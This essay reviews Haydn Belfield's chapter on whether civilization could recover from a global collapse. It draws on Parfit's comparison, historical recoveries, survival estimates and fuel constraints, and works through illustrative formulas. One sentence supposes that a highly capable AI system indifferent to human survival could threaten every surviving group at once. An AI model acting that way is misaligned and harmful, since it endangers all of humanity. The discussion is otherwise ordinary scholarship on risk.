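# Haydn Belfield's "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk"

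## The chapter's question and its argument

"Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" is a chapter by Haydn Belfield, a researcher who works mainly on artificial intelligence and international security. Routledge published it in 2023 as chapter 4 of *How Worlds Collapse*, a volume on how societies collapse and what people today can learn from it. Belfield asks whether survivors could recover from a global collapse of civilization, which has never happened in recorded history, and how the answer affects the seriousness of disasters that kill a great many people but not everyone.

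Four members of a Princeton University research group on global systemic risk edited *How Worlds Collapse*: the sociologist Miguel Centeno, Peter Callahan, Paul Larcey and Thayer Patterson. In its twenty chapters, contributors look for patterns and early warning signs in past societies, including some that survived their disasters. Many chapters cover a single period, such as Eric Cline's on the end of the Bronze Age, Walter Scheidel's on the Roman, Han and Jin empires, and Samuel Cohn's on the Black Death. Belfield's chapter is the last in the 90 pages of theory that open the book. It comes right after a survey by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter of how scholars explain collapse, and an argument by Luke Kemp that inequality and extractive hierarchies make societies fragile. Tainter and Kemp are mostly concerned with why societies break down, while Belfield asks what happens afterwards to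 humanity as a whole.

Belfield came to that question from the study of extreme risks. He joined the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in January 2017 as a research associate and academic project manager, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield* page. The centre studies dangers that could end in human extinction or the collapse of civilization, according to *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, a Future of Life Institute podcast with Belfield as a guest. His topics include societal collapse, climate change and pandemics, but most of his publications concern AI and security, and his Oxford doctoral research is on why some arms control regimes work better than others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) is typical of his work. It proposes institutions for AI modelled on those of nuclear control,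 with access to advanced chips as the incentive to take part. That paper, dated September 2024, lists his affiliation as Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

### What counts as collapse, and as recovery

A *global catastrophe* is an event, such as a large nuclear war, that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide. It need not bring down civilization, since the survivors might keep their governments, power stations and universities running. The EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the further step, *civilizational collapse*, as a drastic and extended fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the entire world.

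Archaeologists and historians usually use "collapse" to mean something smaller. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, reports that Tainter defines it as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Complexity includes social ranks, specialised trades, and a central authority that regulates the economy and enforces rules. Tainter's definition sets no minimum death toll and applies to one society at a time. The western Roman Empire collapsed in this sense, but the collapse was not worldwide, because states in Persia and China carried on. Most of the evidence about collapse therefore comes from cases that would not count as worldwide collapses.

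*Recovery* is also ambiguous, because a society can regain its numbers, its farms or its cities without regaining its industry. The argument about existential risk is concerned with industrial civilization, so an *unrecoverable collapse* is one that people survive but after which industry never returns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper on how AI might destroy civilization, separates how long a collapse lasts from whether it can be reversed. Production and organization might stay low for centuries and still come back, so people living five hundred years into a collapse could not tell a slow recovery from none at all. The new society also doesn't have to rebuild the old institutions and machines to count as recovered.

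An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential for a good future, and *existential risk* is the risk of such an event. A permanent tyranny would qualify, even in a rich, technically advanced world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* also allows that a collapse can be recoverable while humanity suffers another permanent loss, such as the loss of control over its own affairs. So a collapse followed by a complete industrial recovery can still end in an existential catastrophe, and Belfield's main point depends on this.

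### Why recovery decides how bad a catastrophe is

Much of this debate draws on a comparison that the philosopher Derek Parfit made near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

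His reason was that, if humanity does not destroy itself, everything so far may be a tiny fraction of civilized history. He estimated that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. A war that kills the last 1% also prevents all the generations who would have descended from them, and whatever they would have enjoyed, discovered or put right.

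The argument assumes that the survivors or their descendants would rebuild civilization. If rebuilding takes a thousand years and the future lasts a billion, the delay takes up only one part in a million of that future. In long-run value (how good the whole future is, counting every generation), the war that kills 99% is then almost as good as peace. If they never rebuild, and most of the future's value depends on an advanced civilization, the same war is nearly as bad as extinction. With an even chance of recovery, it falls about halfway between peace and extinction. The moral ranking therefore depends largely on a practical question about seeds, fuel and machine tools.

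"Almost level with peace" describes only the long-run total, though the phrase will strike many readers as monstrous. Someone can accept that the totals are nearly the same and still hold that the deaths of nearly eight billion people would be the worst event in history. One might also care about things other than the long-run total. In a history of research on existential risk, Beard and Torres (2024) connect the concern with creating as much value as possible to one strand of the field, *longtermism*, which is closely associated with effective altruism. Another strand grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. A researcher in that tradition can make preventing mass death the goal without asking what share of the next billion years is at stake.

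Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp take the disagreement further in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that abstract definitions often hide moral and empirical assumptions that shape which risks researchers prioritise and which policies they recommend. They would separate the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of whether humanity should exist. This is workable when asking whether survivors could grow food or smelt iron, but much harder for Belfield, who needs some standard for judging one future society better than another.

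### Belfield's three claims

Belfield summarised the chapter in an EA Forum comment written before the publication date of March 30, 2023. This account of his argument is based on that comment and the published details of the volume, not the chapter's full text.

He made three claims:

- A collapse is unlikely to lead to human extinction, though the possibility can't be ruled out.
- An unrecoverable collapse is also unlikely, with the same reservation.
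- The more important question is which ethical and political systems would be dominant in a recovered world, meaning the civilization that exists after a collapse and a successful recovery.

His reason for the last claim was that those systems might be "much worse for our future progress" than the ones dominant today.

Belfield put no numbers on "unlikely" in the comment, and the word covers a wide range of probabilities. A one in twenty chance that a collapse causes human extinction would be unlikely, but it would still be a very large risk by the standards of Parfit's comparison. The reservation therefore matters as much as the claim. A collapse could lead to a permanent loss if a second disaster killed a small and scattered group of survivors, or if the survivors lacked the accessible fuel and metals that the first industrial societies used.

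If extinction and permanent stagnation are both improbable after a collapse, then recovery is the most likely outcome, and even a modest defect in recovered worlds could outweigh the rarer disasters. This reasoning doesn't show that it would, because recovered worlds might be only negligibly worse than ours, or better.

Ladish (2020) raised the issue before Belfield. In an update on research into civilizational collapse, Ladish expected collapses to be mostly temporary but was uncertain how much existential risk the recovered civilization would itself run, and suggested that efforts to improve that civilization might be competitive with other work. Belfield's emphasis is slightly different, on ethical and political systems. These could make a recovered world worse by giving its rulers and citizens worse values, or by making it more likely to destroy itself. Any estimate of what a recovered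 world would be worth should include both possibilities.

### A worked example

A small formula makes the dependence plain. It is an illustration and not Belfield's own. Let *e* be the chance that a collapse ends in extinction and *u* the chance that people survive but never recover an industrial civilization. Let *d* be the average shortfall of a recovered world: the share of long-run value that it loses compared with the future our present world would otherwise have had. If extinction and unrecoverable collapse both count as a total loss, then

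**expected share of long-run value lost = e + u + (1 − e − u) × d**

The first two terms are the chances of losing everything. The last is the chance of recovery multiplied by the average loss after recovery. With purely illustrative values of *e* = 1%, *u* = 4% and *d* = 20%, extinction and permanent collapse together contribute 5 percentage points to the expected loss. Recovery has a probability of 95%, so it contributes 95% of 20%, or 19 points. The expected loss is therefore 24%, and about four fifths of it comes from worlds that recovered.

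With *e* and *u* held at those values, everything turns on *d*:

| Average shortfall of a recovered world (*d*) | Loss from extinction and unrecoverable collapse | Loss from recovered worlds | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% (recovered worlds are better than ours) | 5 points | −9.5 points | −4.5% |
| 0% | 5 points | 0 points | 5% |
| 5.3% | 5 points | 5 points | 10% |
| 20% | 5 points | 19 points | 24% |
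| 50% | 5 points | 47.5 points | 52.5% |

The two sources of loss are equal when *d* is about 5.3%, which is 5 divided by 95. Below that, extinction and permanent collapse dominate and Belfield's ordering of the questions fails, at least if importance means a share of the expected loss. Above it the ordering holds. At a *d* of 20% the difference for anyone choosing what to work on is large. Halving both *e* and *u* brings the total down from 24% to 22%. Halving *d* brings it down to 14.5%. (Whether anybody knows how to halve *d* is another matter, and a problem can be large without being the best one to work on.)

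Because *d* is an average, a value of 20% could mean that every recovered world loses a fifth of its long-run value, or that four recovered worlds in five do as well as ours would have done and the fifth loses everything to a permanent tyranny. The expected loss is 24% in both cases, but the existential risk differs. An existential catastrophe involves losing most of humanity's potential, so the chance of one after a collapse is 5% in the first case, from extinction and failed recovery alone, and 24% in the second, where permanent tyranny also counts.

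Counting an unrecoverable collapse as a total loss assumes that a million years of human life without industry would be worth nothing. Few people believe that on reflection, so the formula somewhat overstates the weight of *u*. The percentages also assume that the collapse has already happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* makes the general point that any recovery estimate based on that assumption must state it. If the chance of a collapse this century were 10%, again for illustration, the expected loss seen from today would be 2.4%.

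Taken alone, Belfield's comment supports only the claim that *d* might be high, which is weaker than a claim about its average. Suppose a recovered world has a 10% chance of being only half as good as ours and would otherwise be just as good. That is a serious prospect, and "much worse" is a fair description of it, but *d* is only 5%, just below the threshold. The possibility of better worlds lowers the average further. People who had lived through a collapse might build more careful institutions than the present ones, and if recovered worlds were on average about 5.3% better than ours, the gain would cancel the whole expected loss from extinction and failed recovery. Even if Belfield is right that both outcomes are unlikely, that does not settle whether *d* is positive or negative.

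## What past collapses show about recovery

The closest evidence for Belfield's first two claims, that extinction and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, comes from regional disasters. Historians and archaeologists have studied many of these, and how fast people seem to have recovered depends a lot on whether one measures population, city size or the complexity of the state.

### The Black Death, Rome and Hiroshima

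The Black Death reached Sicily in October 1347 and was the deadliest epidemic in history as a share of the population. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the toll at about 40% of Europe's people within five years, which agrees with an average over 274 localities. Other estimates reach 60%. In many places the population kept falling until about 1450, partly because the plague kept coming back. Cities had on average regained their old size by 1500, mainly by drawing in migrants, but the countryside recovered more slowly. England had around 5 million people in 1300 and about 3 million in 1500. Estimates usually put the full recovery of Europe's population at about two centuries.

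It is doubtful that the Black Death was a collapse. The plague killed people but did not destroy buildings, tools or livestock, and the kingdoms it struck continued to function. England and France, which were at war when it arrived, kept an unofficial truce from 1347 to 1350 and were campaigning seriously again by 1355. England may have lost 55% of its people, yet Jedwab and colleagues report that its output per person fell by only about 6% in the first year. The Black Death is therefore good evidence that governments can survive mass death, but much weaker evidence about rebuilding after governments have failed.

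The deaths were also very uneven. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) compares pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands before and after the plague, on the reasoning that fields go untilled when half the farmers die. Forest spread over abandoned land in central Italy, but farming kept growing in Poland, and several other regions show little or no sign of the plague. Badly hit areas therefore had less affected ones within reach.

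The city of Rome took far longer to recover. Standard accounts put the ancient city's population at about a million. According to Time magazine, it was 32,000 in 1527, after Charles V's troops plundered the city, and 1,173,034 in 1936. Counting from 546, when the Gothic king Totila sacked the city, Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population.

Rome's peak population is disputed. Storey (1997), in *The population of ancient Rome*, points out that a million people would have meant some 72,000 per square kilometre, about as dense as parts of modern Hong Kong. He estimates roughly 450,000 from house-by-house counts at Pompeii and Ostia. Using the lower estimate shortens the recovery time by only a few decades, because Rome grew quickly after 1862, when it still had only about 200,000 people. It would have passed 450,000 around 1900, a few decades before it passed a million.

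But 1,400 years is a poor estimate of how long civilization in Italy took to recover. Just before the Black Death, northern Italy was the richest economy in Europe and perhaps in the world, while Rome was a fraction of its ancient size. Rome had been huge because it was an imperial capital, with more than 200,000 people on the grain dole under Augustus. Italy could later prosper without a city that large.

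Hiroshima shows that a bombed city can recover. The atomic bomb of August 1945 killed around 140,000 people and destroyed or damaged about nine in ten buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and a few trains were running, and about ten years later the population was back to its earlier level. However, Hiroshima belonged to a country that still had farms, railways and a government, and a large nuclear war could destroy those too.

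### Population downturns over 30,000 years

Famous disasters may be unrepresentative, so it helps to have a larger sample that wasn't chosen for drama. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, compiled one from 16 published regional studies, from the Arctic to the tropics, covering 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dating, which gives the age of organic remains such as charcoal and bone. More people leave more remains, so the number of dated finds from a period is a rough index of population. For each region they fitted a curve of expected growth and counted a downturn whenever the index fell clearly below it.

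They found 154 downturns with a median length of 98 years. Only 29 lasted more than five centuries, and about a third involved a fall of more than half. A downturn ends when the index returns to the range that the growth curve predicts, which can happen well before a full recovery. In 86% of cases, the index was still below its starting level when the downturn ended.

To measure how much a population had regained, they used a score that simplifies to

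**resilience = (D − G) / (D + G)**

where *D* is the depth of the fall and *G* is the gap that remains when the downturn ends. A score of 1 means a full recovery and 0 means none. The median was 0.64. For a population still below its starting level, that corresponds to regaining about 78% of what it had lost. "Most of the way back within a century" is a fair summary of the typical case, with a long tail of slower ones.

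The main finding of Riris and colleagues is that populations with more frequent downturns declined less and recovered better. They suggest that repeated downturns taught people about their land and strengthened the networks they used to share knowledge. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of a running review of research on societal collapse, Jehn (2024) infers that modern civilization might recover slowly because it has little practice at recovering from collapses.

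Some of this correlation may come from how frequency is measured rather than from anything people learned. A downturn's frequency is its place in the region's sequence divided by its own length. A region's tenth downturn scores 200 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, and 20 if it lasted 500. Short downturns therefore automatically count as frequent, and they also have less time to become deep.

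Riris and his co-authors also found no clear cause for 65 of the 154 downturns. Among the rest, environmental causes were the most common, above all drought. John Haldon, a Princeton historian who was not involved in the research, told The New York Times (2024) that "climate is our biggest weak spot". The link to climate is relevant to nuclear winter, though none of the 16 regions faced a climate shock that ruined harvests everywhere at once.

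The most useful finding in these data for the question of extinction is that regional populations repeatedly fell sharply and then grew. Small, isolated communities did not always recover. The Norse settlements in Greenland switched to food from the sea, which protected them from crop failure but left them more exposed to a cooling ocean, and they had disappeared by the end of the fifteenth century.

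### How long complex societies took to grow

A population can return without its states, its writing or its money. Wand and Hoyer (2024), in *The characteristic time scale of cultural evolution*, looked at these directly, using Seshat, a databank in which researchers record the features of past societies century by century. Earlier work had boiled nine characteristics, such as the scale of a society and its layers of administration, down to one score for social complexity. Wand and Hoyer lined up the histories of 23 regions at the point where each crossed from low to high complexity, and fitted a single S-shaped curve to all of them:

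**complexity at time t = b + a / (1 + e^(−c(t − d)))**

Here *b* is the low plateau at the start, *a* + *b* is the high plateau at the end, *c* is the steepness of the climb, and *d* is its midpoint. The climb took about 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with a looser definition of where the plateaus begin. Timing 22 of the regions individually gave a median of 2,100 years.

The curve describes the past better than it predicts. When Wand and Hoyer fitted it to a random half of the data and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. When they fitted it to earlier centuries and predicted roughly the last thousand years of each series, the score dropped to 0.30. There are also few independent checks. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical approaches to history, counts eight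 quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the same databank, Seshat.

A bigger problem for anyone interested in recovery is that the 23 regions include only those that crossed the threshold. Wand and Hoyer had to leave out twelve others that never did, including every region in Oceania. They suspect that many of the twelve needed more time, because their records cover about six centuries on average, against nearly six thousand years for the other 23. They may well be right, but we can't infer how often societies succeed from how long the successful ones typically took.

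The 2,500 years is also the time it took to build complexity up from a low level, rather than to regain it after a collapse. The crises along the way are better evidence about recovery. All of the regions that reached high complexity went through sharp falls, then recovered and surpassed their earlier level. No region rose from low to high complexity under one continuous set of institutions, and in most of them part of the growth came from conquerors or neighbours.

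After a worldwide collapse, a recovering society would not have a more advanced one next door. The closest parallel is probably with what archaeologists call pristine states, which formed with no earlier states nearby to copy. Those of Upper Egypt and the Yellow River valley are examples. They show that states can form this way, but the process could be slow. The only two regions that took more than 4,000 years to develop states, the middle Yellow River valley and the Kachi Plain in what is now Pakistan, both formed pristine states.

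### An estimate of 5,000 years

Jehn adds up figures like these and guesses that people would need about 5,000 years to get from foraging back to industry, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500.

| Step | Typical time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | 2,000 years | Length of population downturns in Riris and colleagues; time that farming took to become established in the Near East |
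| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial society | 2,500 years | Growth period in Wand and Hoyer |
| Pre-industrial society to industry | 500 years | Decline since about 1500 in the share of workers who farm |

Recovery time depends largely on how far survivors fall. If they kept farming, only the last two steps would remain, which would take about 3,000 years. If they kept a society like medieval England's, recovery would take about 500 years.

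The first step is the weakest. Jehn uses population downturns as a proxy for changes in the type of society, assuming that simpler organization supports fewer people. But a group of foragers can shrink and grow back while still foraging. In the data, 31% of downturns lasted between 100 and 500 years and about as many ended within 50, yet Jehn reads the data as showing that most took 100 to 500 years to recover from. He also puts the longest recovery at about 2,000 years, but the figure behind this, 2,070 years, is how long one Near Eastern population took to reach its lowest point. The remaining evidence, on early farming in the Near East, does measure the right thing, but only in one part of the world.

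A step can also take a long time to begin. Modern humans have existed for around 200,000 years but took up farming only in roughly the last 12,000. Jehn recognises this and thinks the first step has a low chance of happening again, unless the stable, warm climate of the past 12,000 years made the difference. This matters less if survivors still have wheat and cattle, because they would not need to domesticate them again.

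The last step, industrialization, is harder to dismiss. It arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. That single case gives a rough idea of how long industrialization takes to emerge, but almost no evidence of how likely it is. It could have been a lucky accident or something that was bound to happen somewhere. China and the Islamic world had complex societies for centuries without industrializing, but this is weak evidence that industry is very unlikely. Once Britain had industrialized, everyone else could copy it, so nobody can know whether another region would have industrialized independently by 1900 or by 2500.

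Jehn thinks survivors would probably get back to pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years, provided the collapse has not wrecked the environment, but he calls anything beyond that quite uncertain. A reader of his essay objected to the premise that societies naturally move towards industry, since some communities have resisted it.

For Parfit's comparison, what matters is the chance of never arriving, and no sum of durations can supply that.

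### From regional disasters to a worldwide collapse

The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of the world's people, but a worldwide collapse could leave no healthy region to send migrants, grain or engineers, and no industrial society has gone through one. Modern people might also find it harder to fall back on older ways of living. Medieval survivors kept using ploughs they already owned, while most farmers in rich countries depend on fuel and fertilizer from far away and have never worked a field with oxen.

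The usual reply is that survivors of a modern collapse would start with enormous advantages, including tools, buildings, improved crops, many books and the knowledge that engines and vaccines are possible. That knowledge is easy to underrate. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did. He also notes that China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in only 50 years by using technology that other countries had already developed.

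But China could learn from countries with working factories, while survivors would have to learn from manuals and broken machines. If they started early, they would presumably industrialize more slowly than China did but faster than eighteenth-century Britain. Their advantage over Britain would shrink as the machines rusted and the people who knew how to run them died.

The historical record gives fairly good support to Belfield's view on extinction. It includes the regional recoveries and the 200,000 years that humans survived, mostly with stone tools and no farms. If natural disasters wiped out a species like ours once every 200,000 years on average, the risk of extinction over a 5,000-year recovery would be about 2.5%. This estimate is rough, because the survivors might inherit a poisoned or badly damaged planet, and because any species able to check its own record will find that it has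 survived so far, however high the risk was.

History strongly supports his second claim up to about the level of the year 1700, but offers very little support beyond that. Complex farming societies arose independently in several parts of the world and repeatedly recovered from crises, so a permanent return to foraging looks unlikely. But industry has only one precedent, which used coal and ores that are now partly gone. The worked example put the chance of an unrecoverable collapse at 4%, though the historical record is just as compatible with 20%.

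## Whether survivors could live and rebuild industry

Where there is no historical evidence, researchers have tried to reason out what survivors would use for food, fuel and building materials. In a long EA Forum post funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse would kill off humanity within about a generation. She left aside the possibility of a second disaster or centuries of stagnation.

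### From collapse to extinction

Rodriguez worked through three imaginary catastrophes:

| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Her verdict on extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to buildings or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

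In one sentence of the post she writes "fairly likely" for the worst case, evidently a slip, since her summary and her last line on the case both have "fairly unlikely". She calls the work a first step and reports spending two or three hours on fallout and about an hour or less on each of the extra questions about the worst case.

Survivors would start by eating whatever was left in shops and grain stores. If four billion people survived, they would eat it all in several months to a year, and Rodriguez expects that violent competition for it would leave 10 to 100 million alive. If only 800,000 survived, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years. The food would spoil before it ran out, but she thinks they would still have well over a decade to learn to feed themselves.

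Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects more than 50 million of them to have the skills and land to carry on after the mildest catastrophe. She contrasts this with the record of stranded explorers, such as the Franklin expedition, whose hundred-odd men died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for millennia. But modern survivors, she argues, would have knives, lighters and books. She checked a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved the explorers and found almost all of them. A commenter on her post was less confident, and warned that starving people might first eat the best wild plants and animals to extinction.

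A nuclear war would also produce fallout. Rodriguez starts from a 1983 estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere lethal to adults. American and Russian arsenals now total about 2,500 megatons, so she scales this down to 7.5%. That area could contain billions of people, because 95% of humanity lives on a tenth of the Earth's land. However, most of the planet would escape lethal doses.

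In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail for years. Belfield cites models in which temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the north and 5–10°C in the south, and expects the cold to last ten years at most. Farming could continue in Australia and New Zealand, and possibly in parts of South America and central Africa. Belfield thinks between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive the famine and fighting. Even the lower end of that range is far above the 100 to 1,000 people Belfield considers enough to repopulate the Earth.

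Her last step is a calculation. If survivors live in *n* separate groups, and each group has the same independent chance *q* of dying out, then

**chance that everyone dies = qⁿ**

For 800,000 survivors this gives:

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all do |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
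| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 90% the highest plausible figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000. At those upper limits, the risk is tiny if people are scattered but quite serious if they are gathered in a few places.

The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that each group survives or dies out independently of the others. If there were a 1% chance that a single cause killed every group, the 1 in 5,000 in the third row would become roughly 1 in 100, almost all of it from that shared cause. Very small groups are also a problem. If 80,000 bands of ten people each had a 99% chance of dying out, about 800 bands would probably survive, but ten people are too few to repopulate the Earth, so the bands would have to find one another. Rodriguez estimates that each of the original bands would need to search an area the size of Oxfordshire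 to meet another. With 99% of them gone, the area would be closer to the size of the United Kingdom.

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers a loss between Rodriguez's second and third cases. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised his chapter, calculates that if 99% of people died, 80 million would remain. That is roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, which was large enough for there to be cities in Egypt and Mesopotamia. Rodriguez thinks extinction might become more likely than not somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors, so 80 million is a thousand times the upper end of her range. But the 80 million are those who survive the disaster itself, and hunger could greatly reduce their number before anyone brought in a harvest.

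### Threats that could reach every group

Anything that could kill scattered groups all over the world would invalidate the calculation. ÓhÉigeartaigh reviewed such threats in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). Natural disasters seem to be the least worrying. One research team used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.6% over a recovery lasting 5,000 years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning that this estimate ignores the fragility of modern civilization, though that fragility matters less once civilization has collapsed.

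Belfield thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction. Engineered organisms are harder to dismiss. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on *mirror bacteria*, synthetic microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in existing life. They argued that these microbes would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. Living in remote bands would offer little protection against microbes that could spread through the whole environment. A highly capable AI system indifferent to human survival could also threaten every group at once.

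These dangers are only partly relevant to Belfield's first claim. An organism or an AI system that can kill everyone might do so without a prior collapse, adding to existential risk without making collapse itself more dangerous. These dangers count against the claim if a collapse leaves people more exposed to them, or if whatever caused the collapse is still there afterwards. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives an example of successive disasters in which nuclear war leaves the world too weak to deflect an asteroid. Even so, he calls extinction "a very high bar" for several threats in combination.

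Experts disagree about how large the remaining risk is. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens this century as high as 1 in 30, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider it extremely low. ÓhÉigeartaigh says that researchers have no comparable extinctions to learn from, so they "must fumble in the dark with what we have".

### Coal, charcoal and scrap metal

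The size of the population, at least, would probably recover. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of podcast interviews, Rodriguez calculates that a population could recover from a 90% loss in about 100 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, 2.2% a year. At 1% a year, her figure for farming societies, it would take about 240 years. The 1% rate looks optimistic. Europe took around two centuries to recover from losing 40% of its population to the Black Death, which implies growth of only about 0.26% a year. At that rate, recovering from a 90% loss would take about 900 years.

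Rebuilding industry is harder because the first industrial societies used up much of the most accessible coal and ore. A Happier World warns that 80 million people would have an incredibly hard time industrializing without accessible coal. Expensive fuel might even stop them from industrializing. If output grew no faster than the population, people would stay poor and might never accumulate the machines that would make fuel cheaper.

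Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is a guide to rebuilding civilization, is more hopeful. He concedes in the 80,000 Hours compilation that survivors would struggle to get much oil. But he says plenty of coal is left, some of it shallow enough for open-cast mining, which needs no tunnels. He thinks a coal shortage would mainly be a problem for survivors far from such a mine, or if the collapse came a century or two from now.

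For those cases he proposes charcoal, which smelters used before coal and which Brazil still uses for a large fraction of its steel. Forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two and provide the wood. Medieval-style windmills and water wheels could generate electricity by turning a simple generator, which is easy to build once someone knows how magnets and copper wire produce a current. This would help power lights and small machines, but it is much less clear that it could supply the heat for steel and cement.

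Dartnell also points out that as the population grows, farms take the land back from the forests. The same thing happened around English towns in the Elizabethan age, when rising wood prices pushed people towards coal. Survivors without coal would have nothing to turn to. They would therefore have a limited period in which to industrialize using charcoal, which might last anywhere from one century to nine at the growth rates above. They would also be trying to industrialize while their population was still small, even though it takes a large population to support specialist trades and a market for factory goods.

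The easiest metal ores may be gone, but most of the metal is still around. In his essay on recovery times, Jehn raised resource depletion as an obstacle, and a reader replied that cities and landfills now hold large quantities of refined metal. Jehn answered that most of it is probably in the United States, central Europe and perhaps China, so survivors would be cut off from it if they were mainly in Africa. One comment in that exchange pointed to Belfield's chapter for more discussion.

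Distance from scrap metal would matter most after a nuclear winter, when the best places to farm would be in the south and most of the scrap in the north. It would matter less in Australia, which has its own cities to salvage and is among the world's largest exporters of both iron ore and coal. Steel left for a thousand years would mostly rust, but rust is iron oxide, like most iron ore, so people could smelt it again if they had enough fuel, such as coal.

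So opinions on recovery differ widely. Ord told 80,000 Hours that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others put the chance of failure at 90%, with very little information behind either figure. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global disasters, is fairly optimistic but warns that a disease might wipe out the grass family, which includes wheat and maize, or that the catastrophe might favour survivors who are less willing to trust strangers. The EA Forum discussion *fruit picking as an existential risk* includes a complaint that researchers on existential risk treat recovery as trivial over long periods "without much argument". It also distinguishes the difficulty of recovering from the difficulty of developing further once a society has used up what it can learn from its predecessor.

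### A model of collapse and recovery

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated ten imagined futures of human civilization over a thousand years, partly to work out how often a distant observer could detect a civilization like ours.

In each simulated year, technology grows by a fixed amount and a stock of resources shrinks by a fixed amount. Civilization collapses when the stock runs out, or sooner if a random disaster strikes. It then lies dormant for a number of years, the *recovery delay*, and restarts with some share of its original resources, the *recovery fraction*.

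Their scenario "Living with the Land" shows how this works. It begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. The delay is 100 years and the recovery fraction is 10%, so it restarts with 60 units, which last only 24 years before the next collapse. From then on it is active for 24 years in every 124. In general, without random disasters,

**share of time active after the first collapse = A / (A + recovery delay)**

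where *A* is the length of each later active period: the recovery fraction times the original resources, divided by yearly use. Here the share is 19%. Doubling the recovery fraction to 20% raises it to 32%, and halving the delay does exactly the same.

Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with small random variations. Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. Across all ten, the average share of time active ranged from 38% to 100%. An authoritarian state short of resources collapsed most often, nearly ten times in a thousand years. The recovery fraction and the rate of resource use generally had the largest effects, but that depends partly on how widely each setting is varied. Blanco and colleagues varied the recovery fraction between 0.10 and 0.80 and resource use between 0.1 and 2.5 units a year.

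Blanco and colleagues say that their values for recovery are "not based on empirical observation". They chose these values to fit a story about how each kind of government would cope. Two scenarios never collapse because their resource use and disaster risk are both set to zero. The standard recovery delays range from zero to 100 years, while Jehn guessed 500 years even for survivors who kept a society like medieval England's.

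The model has a more basic limitation when applied to Belfield's first two claims. Every collapse ends in recovery because the rules don't allow for extinction or permanent collapse, so the model can't estimate the chance of either. It is more useful for showing how a civilization that restarts with too little can collapse again almost immediately. Even there its assumptions are lenient, since each restart gets the same share of the *original* stock, which makes the tenth recovery no harder than the first.

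### One collapse or several

"Unlikely, but can't be ruled out" is a reasonable verdict on extinction if a collapse leaves millions of people spread over several continents. That verdict is much less secure if only tens of thousands survive, or if a threat reaches all the survivors. The arguments about rebuilding industry are less conclusive. Nobody has identified an obstacle that would clearly stop every group of survivors forever, or shown that charcoal and scrap would be enough. The coal still in the ground is the best reason to put the chance of an unrecoverable collapse closer to 4% than 20%, but that reason weakens as people burn more of it.

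Both of Belfield's claims are also easier to defend for one collapse than for many. In the earlier worked example, a collapse had a 5% chance of leading to extinction or permanent failure. At that rate, the chance of a permanent loss over ten collapses would be about 40%. If each recovery used up more of the accessible fuel and the chance of failure doubled each time, starting from 5%, the total would reach 59% after only four collapses.

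The odds might also improve if people learn from repeated downturns, as Riris and colleagues suggest. A society that remembered its last collapse might store seeds and leave some coal in the ground, though this would depend at least as much on its institutions as on its geology.

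## What kind of society would recover, and what AI changes

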